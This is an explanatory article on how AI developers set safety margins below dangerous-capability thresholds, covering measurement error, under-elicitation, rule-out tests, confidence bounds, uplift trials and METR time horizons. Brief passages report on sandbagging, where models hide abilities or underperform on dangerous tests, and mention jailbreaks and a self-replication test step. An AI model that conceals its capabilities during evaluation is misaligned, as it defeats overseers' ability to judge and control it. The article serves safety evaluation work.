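# Safety margins below dangerous AI capability thresholds: allowing for measurement error and under-elicitation

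## What a safety margin below a dangerous capability is for

Developers of advanced AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with little human help. A developer usually decides in advance which test result will require it to strengthen its safeguards. Some developers set that result below the level of ability that worries them, and the gap between the two is a safety margin. The margin is there because a test score can understate a model's ability and can soon go out of date.

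Developers make these commitments in published policies called safety frameworks, which link what a model can do to the protection it needs. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve had defined levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards.

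### One model, one score

Suppose a developer scores its models on a test that runs from 0 to 100. Its experts think a model that scores 60 could give real help to someone planning an attack, so the developer has committed to act at 40. A new model scores 35, so the commitment doesn't require the developer to act. But the decision to do nothing depends on the accuracy of that score, so the developer needs to know what could make it wrong, and by how much.

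In this example, 60 marks the *capability of concern*, the level at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless its developer strengthened the safeguards. The *action threshold* is 40, the result at which the developer must act. The safety margin, which some frameworks call a safety buffer, is the 20 points between them, not the 25 points between this model's score and 60, because a developer sets the margin once for every model it will test. The hardest case is a model that scores 39, because it gets no extra safeguards and the only protection left is the 21 points between its score and 60.

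Real frameworks normally describe the capability of concern in words rather than as a score. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, includes a model that can significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Somebody has to decide that concern begins there and work out what test score corresponds to it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers first say how much risk is too much, in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. They then trace how a model's abilities could lead to that harm and look for the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The paper calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, since harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. The 60 is therefore a judgement and can be wrong. If danger really starts at 45,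 three quarters of the margin has gone before anyone runs a test, and careful testing cannot restore it.

What an AI model can do also depends on how people alter and use it after training. Training produces the model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers that hold everything it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for example by *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of further training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can sharpen a skill or remove the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, a memory and the chance to work in repeated steps. A better scaffold gets more out of the same weights. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through fine-tuning, better scaffolds, better prompts or more computation.

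Developers have tended to count abilities that other people could cheaply add to a model as part of what it can do. Anthropic (2023) classed a model as more dangerous if it could do the dangerous thing after extra work costing less than 1% of its training cost. The company noted that fine-tuning could almost certainly remove trained-in refusals within that budget. Google DeepMind likewise counts any fine-tuning and scaffolding that it can reasonably foresee. Both rules reflect the worry that someone could steal the weights and run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Testing the model only as shipped, refusals included, therefore doesn't measure what a thief could do with it.

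### Four ways for 35 to be wrong

The most obvious source of error is chance. A test has a limited number of tasks, and a model does not give the same answer every time, so a second run might score 32 or 38, and an occasional run might score 41 and trigger the full response. Chance can make a score too high or too low. Adding tasks and repeating runs reduces this error, which makes it the easiest of the four to measure.

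A tester can also fail to elicit the model's best work, which is called *under-elicitation*. If the tester used plain prompts, but a good scaffold with a tool for running code would have brought the same model to 47, the model was above the action threshold all along. Even competent testers make this mistake. In the public history of its framework, Anthropic (2026) conceded in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial shortfall was low. Refusals also lower the score, because the tester marks a failure when the model declines a task it is able to do.

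Under-elicitation also includes testing a weaker system than the one the company sells. A company might test a bare model under a tight limit on computation and then sell it with web search, code execution and hours of working time, even though this stronger set-up was already available at the time of the test. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers that sign the code must match their elicitation both to what likely misusers could manage and to how the developers expect people to use the model.

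A model can also improve after the assessment. The weights stay the same, but eight months later somebody publishes a scaffold that brings the model to 55. No tester could have found this, because nobody had invented it yet. Better testing reduces under-elicitation but does nothing about later inventions. A developer that learns of such an improvement can restrict the model on its own service. It cannot recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen, so for those the assessment has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

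The remaining gap concerns the next model, which the developer is already training while it relies on the result for this one. The next model might go from below 40 to above 60 before anyone tests it. Anthropic gave the practical reasons in 2023: developers train models in discrete sizes, testing one halfway through training takes effort, and a serious test can be very slow because it is likely to need its own fine-tuning. Developers measure how far apart two models are in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets from one unit of computation what used to take three, a model trained on one unit with that method counts as three. Google DeepMind roughly estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute goes with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

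### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

If a model writes a working attack program during a test, it can write one. If it does not, then either it cannot or the tester did not find the way to make it. Chance aside, this pushes the error in one direction only, and a little notation makes the reason clear. Write *T* for the methods the tester tried and *U* for all the methods that anyone could use on the model:

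test result = best score over *T* ≤ best score over *U* = the model's real ability

The methods tried in a test are all among those available to users, so the test result can equal the model's ability but cannot exceed it. Methods invented later give users more options without changing which ones were tested.

Successes can also mislead. The questions may have been in the model's training data, a grader may have been too generous, and making a weapon takes more than answering biology questions well. A tester can investigate these problems by reading the transcript, changing the questions or bringing in a second grader. Failures are harder to check, because a transcript may reveal a refusal or a broken tool but can't show whether a prompt nobody thought of would have worked.

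Developers have accepted in their own frameworks that tests can underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on a generative model's capabilities. It added that a more advanced model might recognise certain tests and conceal its abilities. OpenAI, in a passage that METR quotes, regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

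The size of the shortfall depends on how hard other people try to draw out the capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that others may put significantly more effort into this than the company puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its tests have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research. Google DeepMind does not expect any other group to work much harder at that than it does, so it may also use its own experience of speeding up its research as evidence of what its models can do. That seems right up to a point. Where the tester already has the best methods, *T* is nearly as large as *U*, but a gap remains, mostly because of methods people invent later.

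The two mistakes also have different consequences. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, a false alarm meant pausing training while staff checked the result, wrote better tests and amended the framework. If a model had already passed the level of concern, the company was to lock down the weights immediately and convene senior staff to decide whether to delete them. A pause is expensive, but the company can end it, whereas nobody can undo the theft of a dangerous model.

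None of this justifies an action threshold of zero. A model that fails a test could still have almost any hidden ability if one imagines enough untried methods, so a developer that reasoned this way would have to treat every model as dangerous. The asymmetry is a reason to set the threshold below the dangerous capability, but how far below is an empirical question that depends on how much tests have missed in the past and how quickly models improve.

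### How the idea entered AI policy

Anthropic's framework of September 2023 sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic set its tests for the next level to trigger slightly below the capabilities that concerned it, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, promised "early warning evaluations" that a model would trigger some way before reaching a critical level. If safeguards were not ready by then, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached the critical level unprotected.

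Both companies justified the size of the buffer by progress between one round of tests and the next, not by chance error or weak elicitation. Yet Anthropic also relied on the buffer to cover weak elicitation. It expected that if staff found they had under-elicited a deployed model, in most cases the company would not have to withdraw it because of the buffer. This may well be true for that model. But a successor scaled up from it starts closer to the dangerous capability than anyone thinks, so the same buffer has to cover both the under-elicitation and the successor's added capability.

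*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scoring exercise, says that Google DeepMind's phrase "safety buffer" probably refers to improvements made to a model after training, and recommends that the company make this explicit. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, is clearer. Developers that sign it must apply a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for uncertainties such as capability gains after the assessment, under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. It must also allow for safeguards that fail or that people get around, so it covers more than the distance between two points on a capability scale.

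The two companies' approaches have since diverged. Google DeepMind still uses alert thresholds, its term for results indicating that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, still lists capability thresholds, but Anthropic writes that it currently cannot give very specific detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed them.

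A margin can also give a developer time to build safeguards. A developer that needs a year to secure its model weights would want a margin even if its tests were perfect.

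## Choosing the test, the unit and the allowance for chance error

A test of the dangerous capability itself gives no warning, because the first model to pass it is already dangerous. A developer that wants a margin needs an easier test that a model will pass earlier. It also needs a unit for the distance between the two tests, and a rule for how much of that distance could be due to chance.

### Easier tests that models pass first

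A *rule-out test* is an easier task that any model capable of the dangerous task could also do, so failing it is evidence that the dangerous capability is absent. Passing it is much weaker evidence that the capability is present. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks the reader to name the capital of Laos and then offers four options: London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Batalis uses the example to show that the two questions yield different kinds of evidence, but it also illustrates the difference between failing and passing a rule-out test. Anyone who knows the answer can find it in the list, so a wrong choice is strong evidence of ignorance. A right choice is weak evidence of knowledge, since a reader who has heard of the other three cities can choose Vientiane by elimination.

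The version of Anthropic's framework effective from March 2025 set two capability thresholds for automated AI research and used a rule-out test for both. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up model improvement. Because checking whether a model can do a whole job is slow, the company instead set a checkpoint based on whether a model could complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks unaided. It considered both thresholds ruled out as long as its models could not do this. The company aimed to have met its next security standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It also promised to publish an update and begin testing for the full thresholds at that point.

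The inference is fairly safe for the lower threshold, because a model can't do a junior researcher's job if it can't manage half a day of programming. It is less safe for the higher threshold, because a model limited to one-hour tasks might still speed up research a good deal by running thousands of them at once. The phrase "a wide range" also doesn't set a clear pass mark, so two people could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached the checkpoint.

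The design of Anthropic's 2024 tests made the inference stronger. A model that passed a "red line" test needed the next level of safeguards. A "yellow line" test took less effort to run and was designed so that any model that failed it would also fail the red-line test. One red-line test checked whether a model could operate and spread on its own, and one of its steps was to register a misspelt version of the company's web address. The yellow-line version left out that step because good misspellings are scarce, and a model that couldn't complete the remaining steps couldn't complete the full task.

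The red line was a further factor of six in effective compute below the abilities that worried the company. If a model passed a yellow-line test, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it had either put stronger safeguards in place or run new tests showing that the model was still below the red line. The second option let the company replace a yellow line that had been set too low without giving up any of the sixfold margin. But a developer should not count the distance between yellow and red as part of the margin, because nobody had quantified it, and a yellow-line test that left out only one easy step might give almost no warning.

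A rule-out test works only while models fail it, and the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint soon stopped working. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Developers could then no longer rely on models failing two-to-eight-hour tasks to rule out dangerous capabilities. METR had lengthened its tests in January, but its *Progress Report* (2026) called even the expanded set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solved most of it.

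Anthropic has since changed its test. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, under the July 2026 framework, a model meets the AI research threshold if capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause. By early November, the company had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, read a METR investigation of the company's progress and concluded that it had probably already met the threshold, though METR had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative.

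Models can't saturate a measure like this, and it tracks what people worry about. But it has no easier stage that models would reach first. METR compared the year to October 2026 with the year before, so much of the acceleration had happened by the time anyone could measure it. Only the wording about expected progress leaves time to act beforehand, and it depends on a forecast.

### What to measure the distance in

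Suppose a developer keeps a 20-point margin but switches to a harder test, on which the action threshold is a score of 5 and the capability of concern corresponds to a score of 25. This margin is as wide in points as one from 40 to 60, but a model has to improve more than twice as much to cross it.

This happens because scores bunch up at the ends of the scale. A model that solves almost nothing must improve a lot before it gains many points, whereas in the middle of the range a small improvement brings many tasks within reach at once. Statisticians often describe the pattern with a logistic curve. If *a* is the model's ability and *d* the difficulty of the tasks, the expected success rate *p* is

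*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)), which rearranges to *a* − *d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The last expression is the *log-odds* of success. Unlike points, log-odds change by the same amount for equal changes in ability anywhere on the scale.

| Change in score | Points | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 15 | 1.56 |
| 50% to 80% | 30 | 1.39 |
| 40% to 60% | 20 | 0.81 |
| 5% to 25% | 20 | 1.85 |

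Going from 5% to 20% takes a larger gain in ability than going from 50% to 80%, although it adds half as many points. A margin of a fixed number of points therefore represents the smallest gain in ability around the middle of the scale, where a developer is likely to put a threshold if it wants the test to distinguish well between levels of ability. The formula assumes that the tasks are about equally hard and that a single number captures ability. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so a developer should fit the curve to several models' results before relying on it.

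A margin in log-odds applies to only one test. Effective compute gives several tests a common scale, and it relates directly to the size of the next training run, which the developer decides. Anthropic defined a *K*-fold increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what *K* times the training computation would have given the baseline model. To convert a margin into this unit, the developer also has to measure how fast scores rise with computation. If each doubling of effective compute added 0.3 to the log-odds, the step from 40% to 60% would be about 2.7 doublings, or a factor of 6.5. At the same rate, the step from 5% to 25% would be a factor of about 70. A developer that promised a sixfold margin and implemented it as 20 percentage points could therefore be close to its promise on one test and far above it on another.

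Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the concept. The unit also leaves out improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompts and scaffolds. Anthropic said it had no metric yet for fine-tuning and elicitation work, so it called for a full assessment after six months of such work had accumulated or after a fourfold rise in effective compute.

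Task length is easier to picture. The method that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out starts from how long skilled people take over each task, and then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. As METR (2026) gives the formula in a technical note, the task length at which a model succeeds with probability *p* is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 12 hours and β at 1, the same model has an 80% horizon of only three hours, so a framework that uses this unit has to state the reliability it means. Nor does a 50% horizon mean that every task is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the dangerous task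 resembles the ones in the first group, the average is no comfort.

Equal multiples of task length don't always mean equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. A tenfold margin set in the lower range would therefore have given little protection.

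The tasks also differ from real work. METR draws them mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and makes them self-contained so that a computer can mark them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A developer that sets its threshold on self-contained tasks but worries about messier ones gets some extra margin from this difference. However, the developer did not choose the size of that margin, and better tools could remove it.

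*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) does favour ratios. It varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete METR's tasks. A systematic error in those times, as large as the spread between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that stretches every model's horizon alike cancels out when one horizon is divided by another, so "a quarter of the horizon of model X", with both measured on the same tasks, is a more reliable line than "eight hours".

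People building safeguards need to know how many months they have, but the amount of progress in a month varies. Cotra puts the trend from 2019 to 2025 at slightly less than two doublings of the time horizon a year, so a margin of one doubling would last a little over six months. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by one and a quarter doublings in two and a half months, and at that pace the same margin would last two months, though Cotra advises against taking Opus 4.6's horizon literally. It makes sense to set the margin in log-odds or effective compute, translate it into a score for each test, and treat any figure in months as a forecast that the developer will have to revise.

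### Acting on the upper bound

Once the threshold is a score, a developer can allow for chance error by acting if the upper confidence bound on the model's success rate reaches the threshold. This bound is the highest success rate that is still reasonably plausible given the test result. If the developer repeated the whole test many times with fresh tasks, a one-sided 95% bound would be at or above the model's true success rate in about 95% of the repeats.

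Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supplies most of the method. Miller treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of tasks that the tester might have used, and the score as an estimate of the success rate over the whole pool. The *standard error* is the typical distance between that estimate and the truth. For *n* independent tasks marked right or wrong, and an observed success rate *s*,

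standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

upper bound = *s* + 1.645 × standard error

Miller's intervals use 1.96, which allows for error in both directions. The rule here is meant to prevent underestimating the model, so it uses 1.645, which puts the whole 5% on the side where the model is better than its score.

On a test of 40 tasks with an action threshold of 50%, a model solves 14, or 35%. The standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40), about 7.5 points, and the upper bound is 35 + 12.4, or 47%. The developer doesn't have to act, but the result is close. An exact calculation, which is more reliable than the formula with so few tasks, puts the bound at about 49%. If the model had solved one more task, even the simple formula would have given 50.1%, and the developer would have had to act.

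In practice, the rule lowers the score that triggers action from 20 tasks out of 40 to 15. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% will solve fewer than 20 of the 40 tasks about 44% of the time, so a developer that compared the raw score with the threshold would miss such a model that often. Using the bound reduces the chance of a miss to about 4%. It also causes more false alarms, since a model with a true success rate of 30% will solve 15 or more tasks about one time in five.

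A developer can reduce these false alarms by using a larger test. On 400 independent tasks, a model could score almost 46% before the bound reached 50%. The opposite rule, under which a developer acts only once the score is significantly *above* the threshold, would give developers a reason to run small tests, because the less data they collected, the harder it would be to show that a model had crossed the threshold. A developer that uses the bound should leave chance error out of the rest of its margin, or it will allow for the same error twice.

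### Related tasks and repeated runs

The formula treats tasks as independent, but ten questions about the same laboratory procedure are not, because a model that misunderstands the procedure will get most of them wrong. Miller handles this with *clustered* standard errors. For every pair of tasks in the same group, the calculation multiplies the two tasks' deviations from the average score and adds the product to the variance, which is the square of the standard error. If the model tends to pass or fail the tasks in a group together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

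With groups of equal size *m* and a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Suppose the 40 tasks are eight scenarios of five tasks each, with a correlation of 0.25. The variance doubles, and the 40 tasks give only as much information as 20 independent ones. The standard error rises to 10.7 points and the upper bound to 53%, so the developer must act even though the score is still 35%.

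Doubling the standard error is within the range Miller found when comparing clustered and naive errors on real results from Anthropic's models. The clustered error was three times the naive one on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, 1.9 times on a mathematics test that puts the same 250 problems into ten languages, and only 1.1 times on a second reading test. Tripling the error in the 40-task example would push the bound above 70%. The grouping has to come from how the tasks were written, so an outsider who sees only a score and a number of tasks can't check the bound.

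Repeating the test on the same tasks reduces the error that comes from the model giving different answers on different runs, but not the error that comes from the choice of tasks. In an example of Miller's, where difficulty varies evenly from trivial to impossible, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, answering six times cuts it by five ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against making the model's answers less random just to reduce the variance of the score. Doing so changes the model under test, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the smallest variance a tester can reach.

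The formula fails when a model solves nothing, because with *s* at zero the standard error is also zero, as if the true success rate were known to be exactly zero. The usual replacement is the *rule of three*. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n*. After 40 failures in 40 attempts, the true rate could still be about 7%.

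At a 7% success rate, fifty independent attempts would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. A test with no successes can therefore be compatible with near-certain success for a patient attacker who can recognise a working answer. Lowering the upper bound to 1% takes about 300 failures with no successes. If the claim is about a kind of task, those failures must be on different tasks, because 300 attempts at one puzzle give a bound for that puzzle alone.

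### A trial that found no significant difference

A developer can also measure *uplift*, which is how much better people perform with the model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them first received four hours of training in how to use large language models. A random half could then use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

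The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main measure of success was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

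"No significant difference" is a fair description of that result but easy to misread. The interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. If between six and seven novices in a hundred succeed unaided, the top of the interval corresponds to about 17 in a hundred with AI. Suppose a developer had promised to act if a model doubled novices' chances of success. Even the less strict one-sided upper bound is roughly 2.2, so under the rule the developer would have to act on this trial, although the assisted group did slightly worse. It would not have to act if the threshold were a tripling.

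The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, which would have given a trial of this size a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need around 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate.

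Other measures in the same trial favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and in 21 of them more of the AI group succeeded. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence of a benefit than a planned one would be. For a safety margin, the upper end of the interval matters most, and both analyses put it at 2.62.

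Almost everyone failed the full sequence, so the trial could barely detect an effect of AI on it, but the intermediate stages were easier and had enough successes to compare. A developer planning such a trial would do better to attach its action threshold to a stage that perhaps a third of unaided novices reach. The result will also become outdated, because it concerns the models of mid-2025 as novices used them, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

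### The error bars on frontier models

The time horizon is among the most closely watched measures of AI capability, and its error bars are wide. METR calculates them with a *bootstrap*. It draws task families at random from its own set, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful for a horizon, which comes from fitting a curve to results on related tasks.

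Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end, which is the one that matters for a safety decision, is five and a half times the estimate, while the lower end is less than half of it. The interval is lopsided because METR has too few long tasks. It has plenty of evidence that the model can do short tasks but little about where it begins to fail, so the data limit how low the horizon could be much more tightly than how high.

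Adding tasks of the right length narrows the interval. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the number taking eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). Even then, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others. A year earlier, there had been a similar shortage of shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original chart, points out that the leading models of 2025 moved through horizons of one to four hours, where METR had just 14 tasks. With 14 independent tasks and a success rate of 50%, a 95% interval extends 26 percentage points either way.

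With an action threshold of eight hours, Opus 4.5's estimate of about five hours was below the threshold, but its upper bound, 2.3 times the estimate, was above 11 hours. A developer following the confidence-bound rule would therefore have acted one model sooner than a developer going by the estimate. The rule penalizes the developer for a gap in the test rather than for anything the model did, which gives the developer a reason to close the gap.

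The intervals cover only chance error from the choice of tasks and attempts. METR (2026) lists errors they leave out. For recent models, other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%, enough to bring a 12-hour estimate back under eight hours, and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. ErnestScribbler found that the intervals should be 14% wider to reflect uncertainty about how long people take, and that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Testing a model on more tasks doesn't remove these errors, so a developer has to allow for them separately.

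Wide intervals also make it hard to rank models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, written in April 2026, predicted that METR would find Anthropic's Claude Mythos significantly better than Opus 4.5 but not significantly better than Opus 4.6. This is too pessimistic for a comparison of two models, because METR calculates each model's interval separately even though all the models attempt the same tasks. Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's task by task, which removes the variation they share. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the scores were independent. This does not help when comparing a single model with a fixed line, as an action threshold requires.

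In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November it had published a quarterly update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, estimates how long a task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The model had saturated ten of the available benchmarks, so the analysis adds imaginary ones on which it scores zero. With three of these, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimated horizon is 43 minutes, with an interval from 10 minutes to 5.1 hours. With a single imaginary benchmark at one hour, the estimate is 1.1 hours. The upper bound therefore depends on tasks that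 nobody has written. Until somebody writes them, a developer with a threshold in that range has no upper bound it can use to show that the model is below the threshold.

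## Estimating how far a test falls short of what the model can do

A confidence bound accounts for chance variation in a model's score, but not for a test that gets less out of the model than an attacker would. Adding tasks to such a test only makes the low score more precise. A developer has to estimate the shortfall separately, starting with why the model failed.

### Refusals and poor prompts

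Refusals are the easiest cause of a shortfall to find, because the transcript shows the model declining the task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide to practice among the leading developers, suggests keeping a low-refusal version of each model only for testing. Attackers can get around refusals by fine-tuning the model, and even those with few resources can use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse.

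Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model trained not to refuse dangerous tasks explicitly may instead underperform on them without saying so. A tester can look for this by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. If the model does well on the harmless task and badly on the dangerous one, it is probably holding back.

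Scores that change when a prompt is reworded are a sign of poor prompts. The Frontier Model Forum treats erratic results on similar tasks as something that may come from a fault in the test rather than from the model. To address this, testers can try several prompts and keep the one that works best on tasks that don't count towards the final score. Otherwise they may pick a prompt that scored well by chance.

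No prompt is best for every model. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave several models an incentive to answer general-knowledge questions wrongly, then tried to recover their real ability. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%.

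### Scaffolds

With a weak scaffold, a model may identify the next step but have no way to carry it out, or lose track of what it has already tried. Running the same model on the same tasks with a better scaffold checks for this directly.

METR measures time horizons mostly with two of its own general-purpose scaffolds, and sceptics suspected that commercial coding tools would get more out of the models. METR (2026) tested this in February by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step.

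The commercial tools had no clear advantage. When METR resampled its tasks, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. To check whether Claude Code had run out of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), METR raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. Some of the failures were scoring errors, in which the scoring had rejected correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks.

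A share of 50.7% means that the data don't favour either scaffold, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. If the estimates for both scaffolds have errors of that size and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% upper bound on the gain from switching is

exp(1.645 × ln 2.3 / 1.96) ≈ 2.0

The comparison does not rule out that Claude Code doubles the horizon. A developer relying on the comparison should allow for a doubling or run more tasks.

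Specialised work can show far larger gaps. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. The increase from 5% to 71% is 3.8 in log-odds, almost five times the width of a margin from 40% to 60%. METR's null result is probably partly because ReAct already lets a model run code and learn from the result. It is not evidence about tests that lack those basic features.

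### Token budgets

Testers limit how many tokens a model may use on a task because tokens cost money. If many runs end because they reach that limit, rather than because the model finished or began repeating itself, the score partly reflects the limit.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. The models could submit any number of answers, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain over the largest budget testers commonly use.

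| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

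The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the starting budgets were large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on them when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

Cyberattack tasks respond most consistently to larger token budgets, and they matter most for a safety margin. All ten models that AISI ran on its shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found gains of up to 59% on longer simulated attacks between 10 million and 100 million tokens,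 with no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get these gains.

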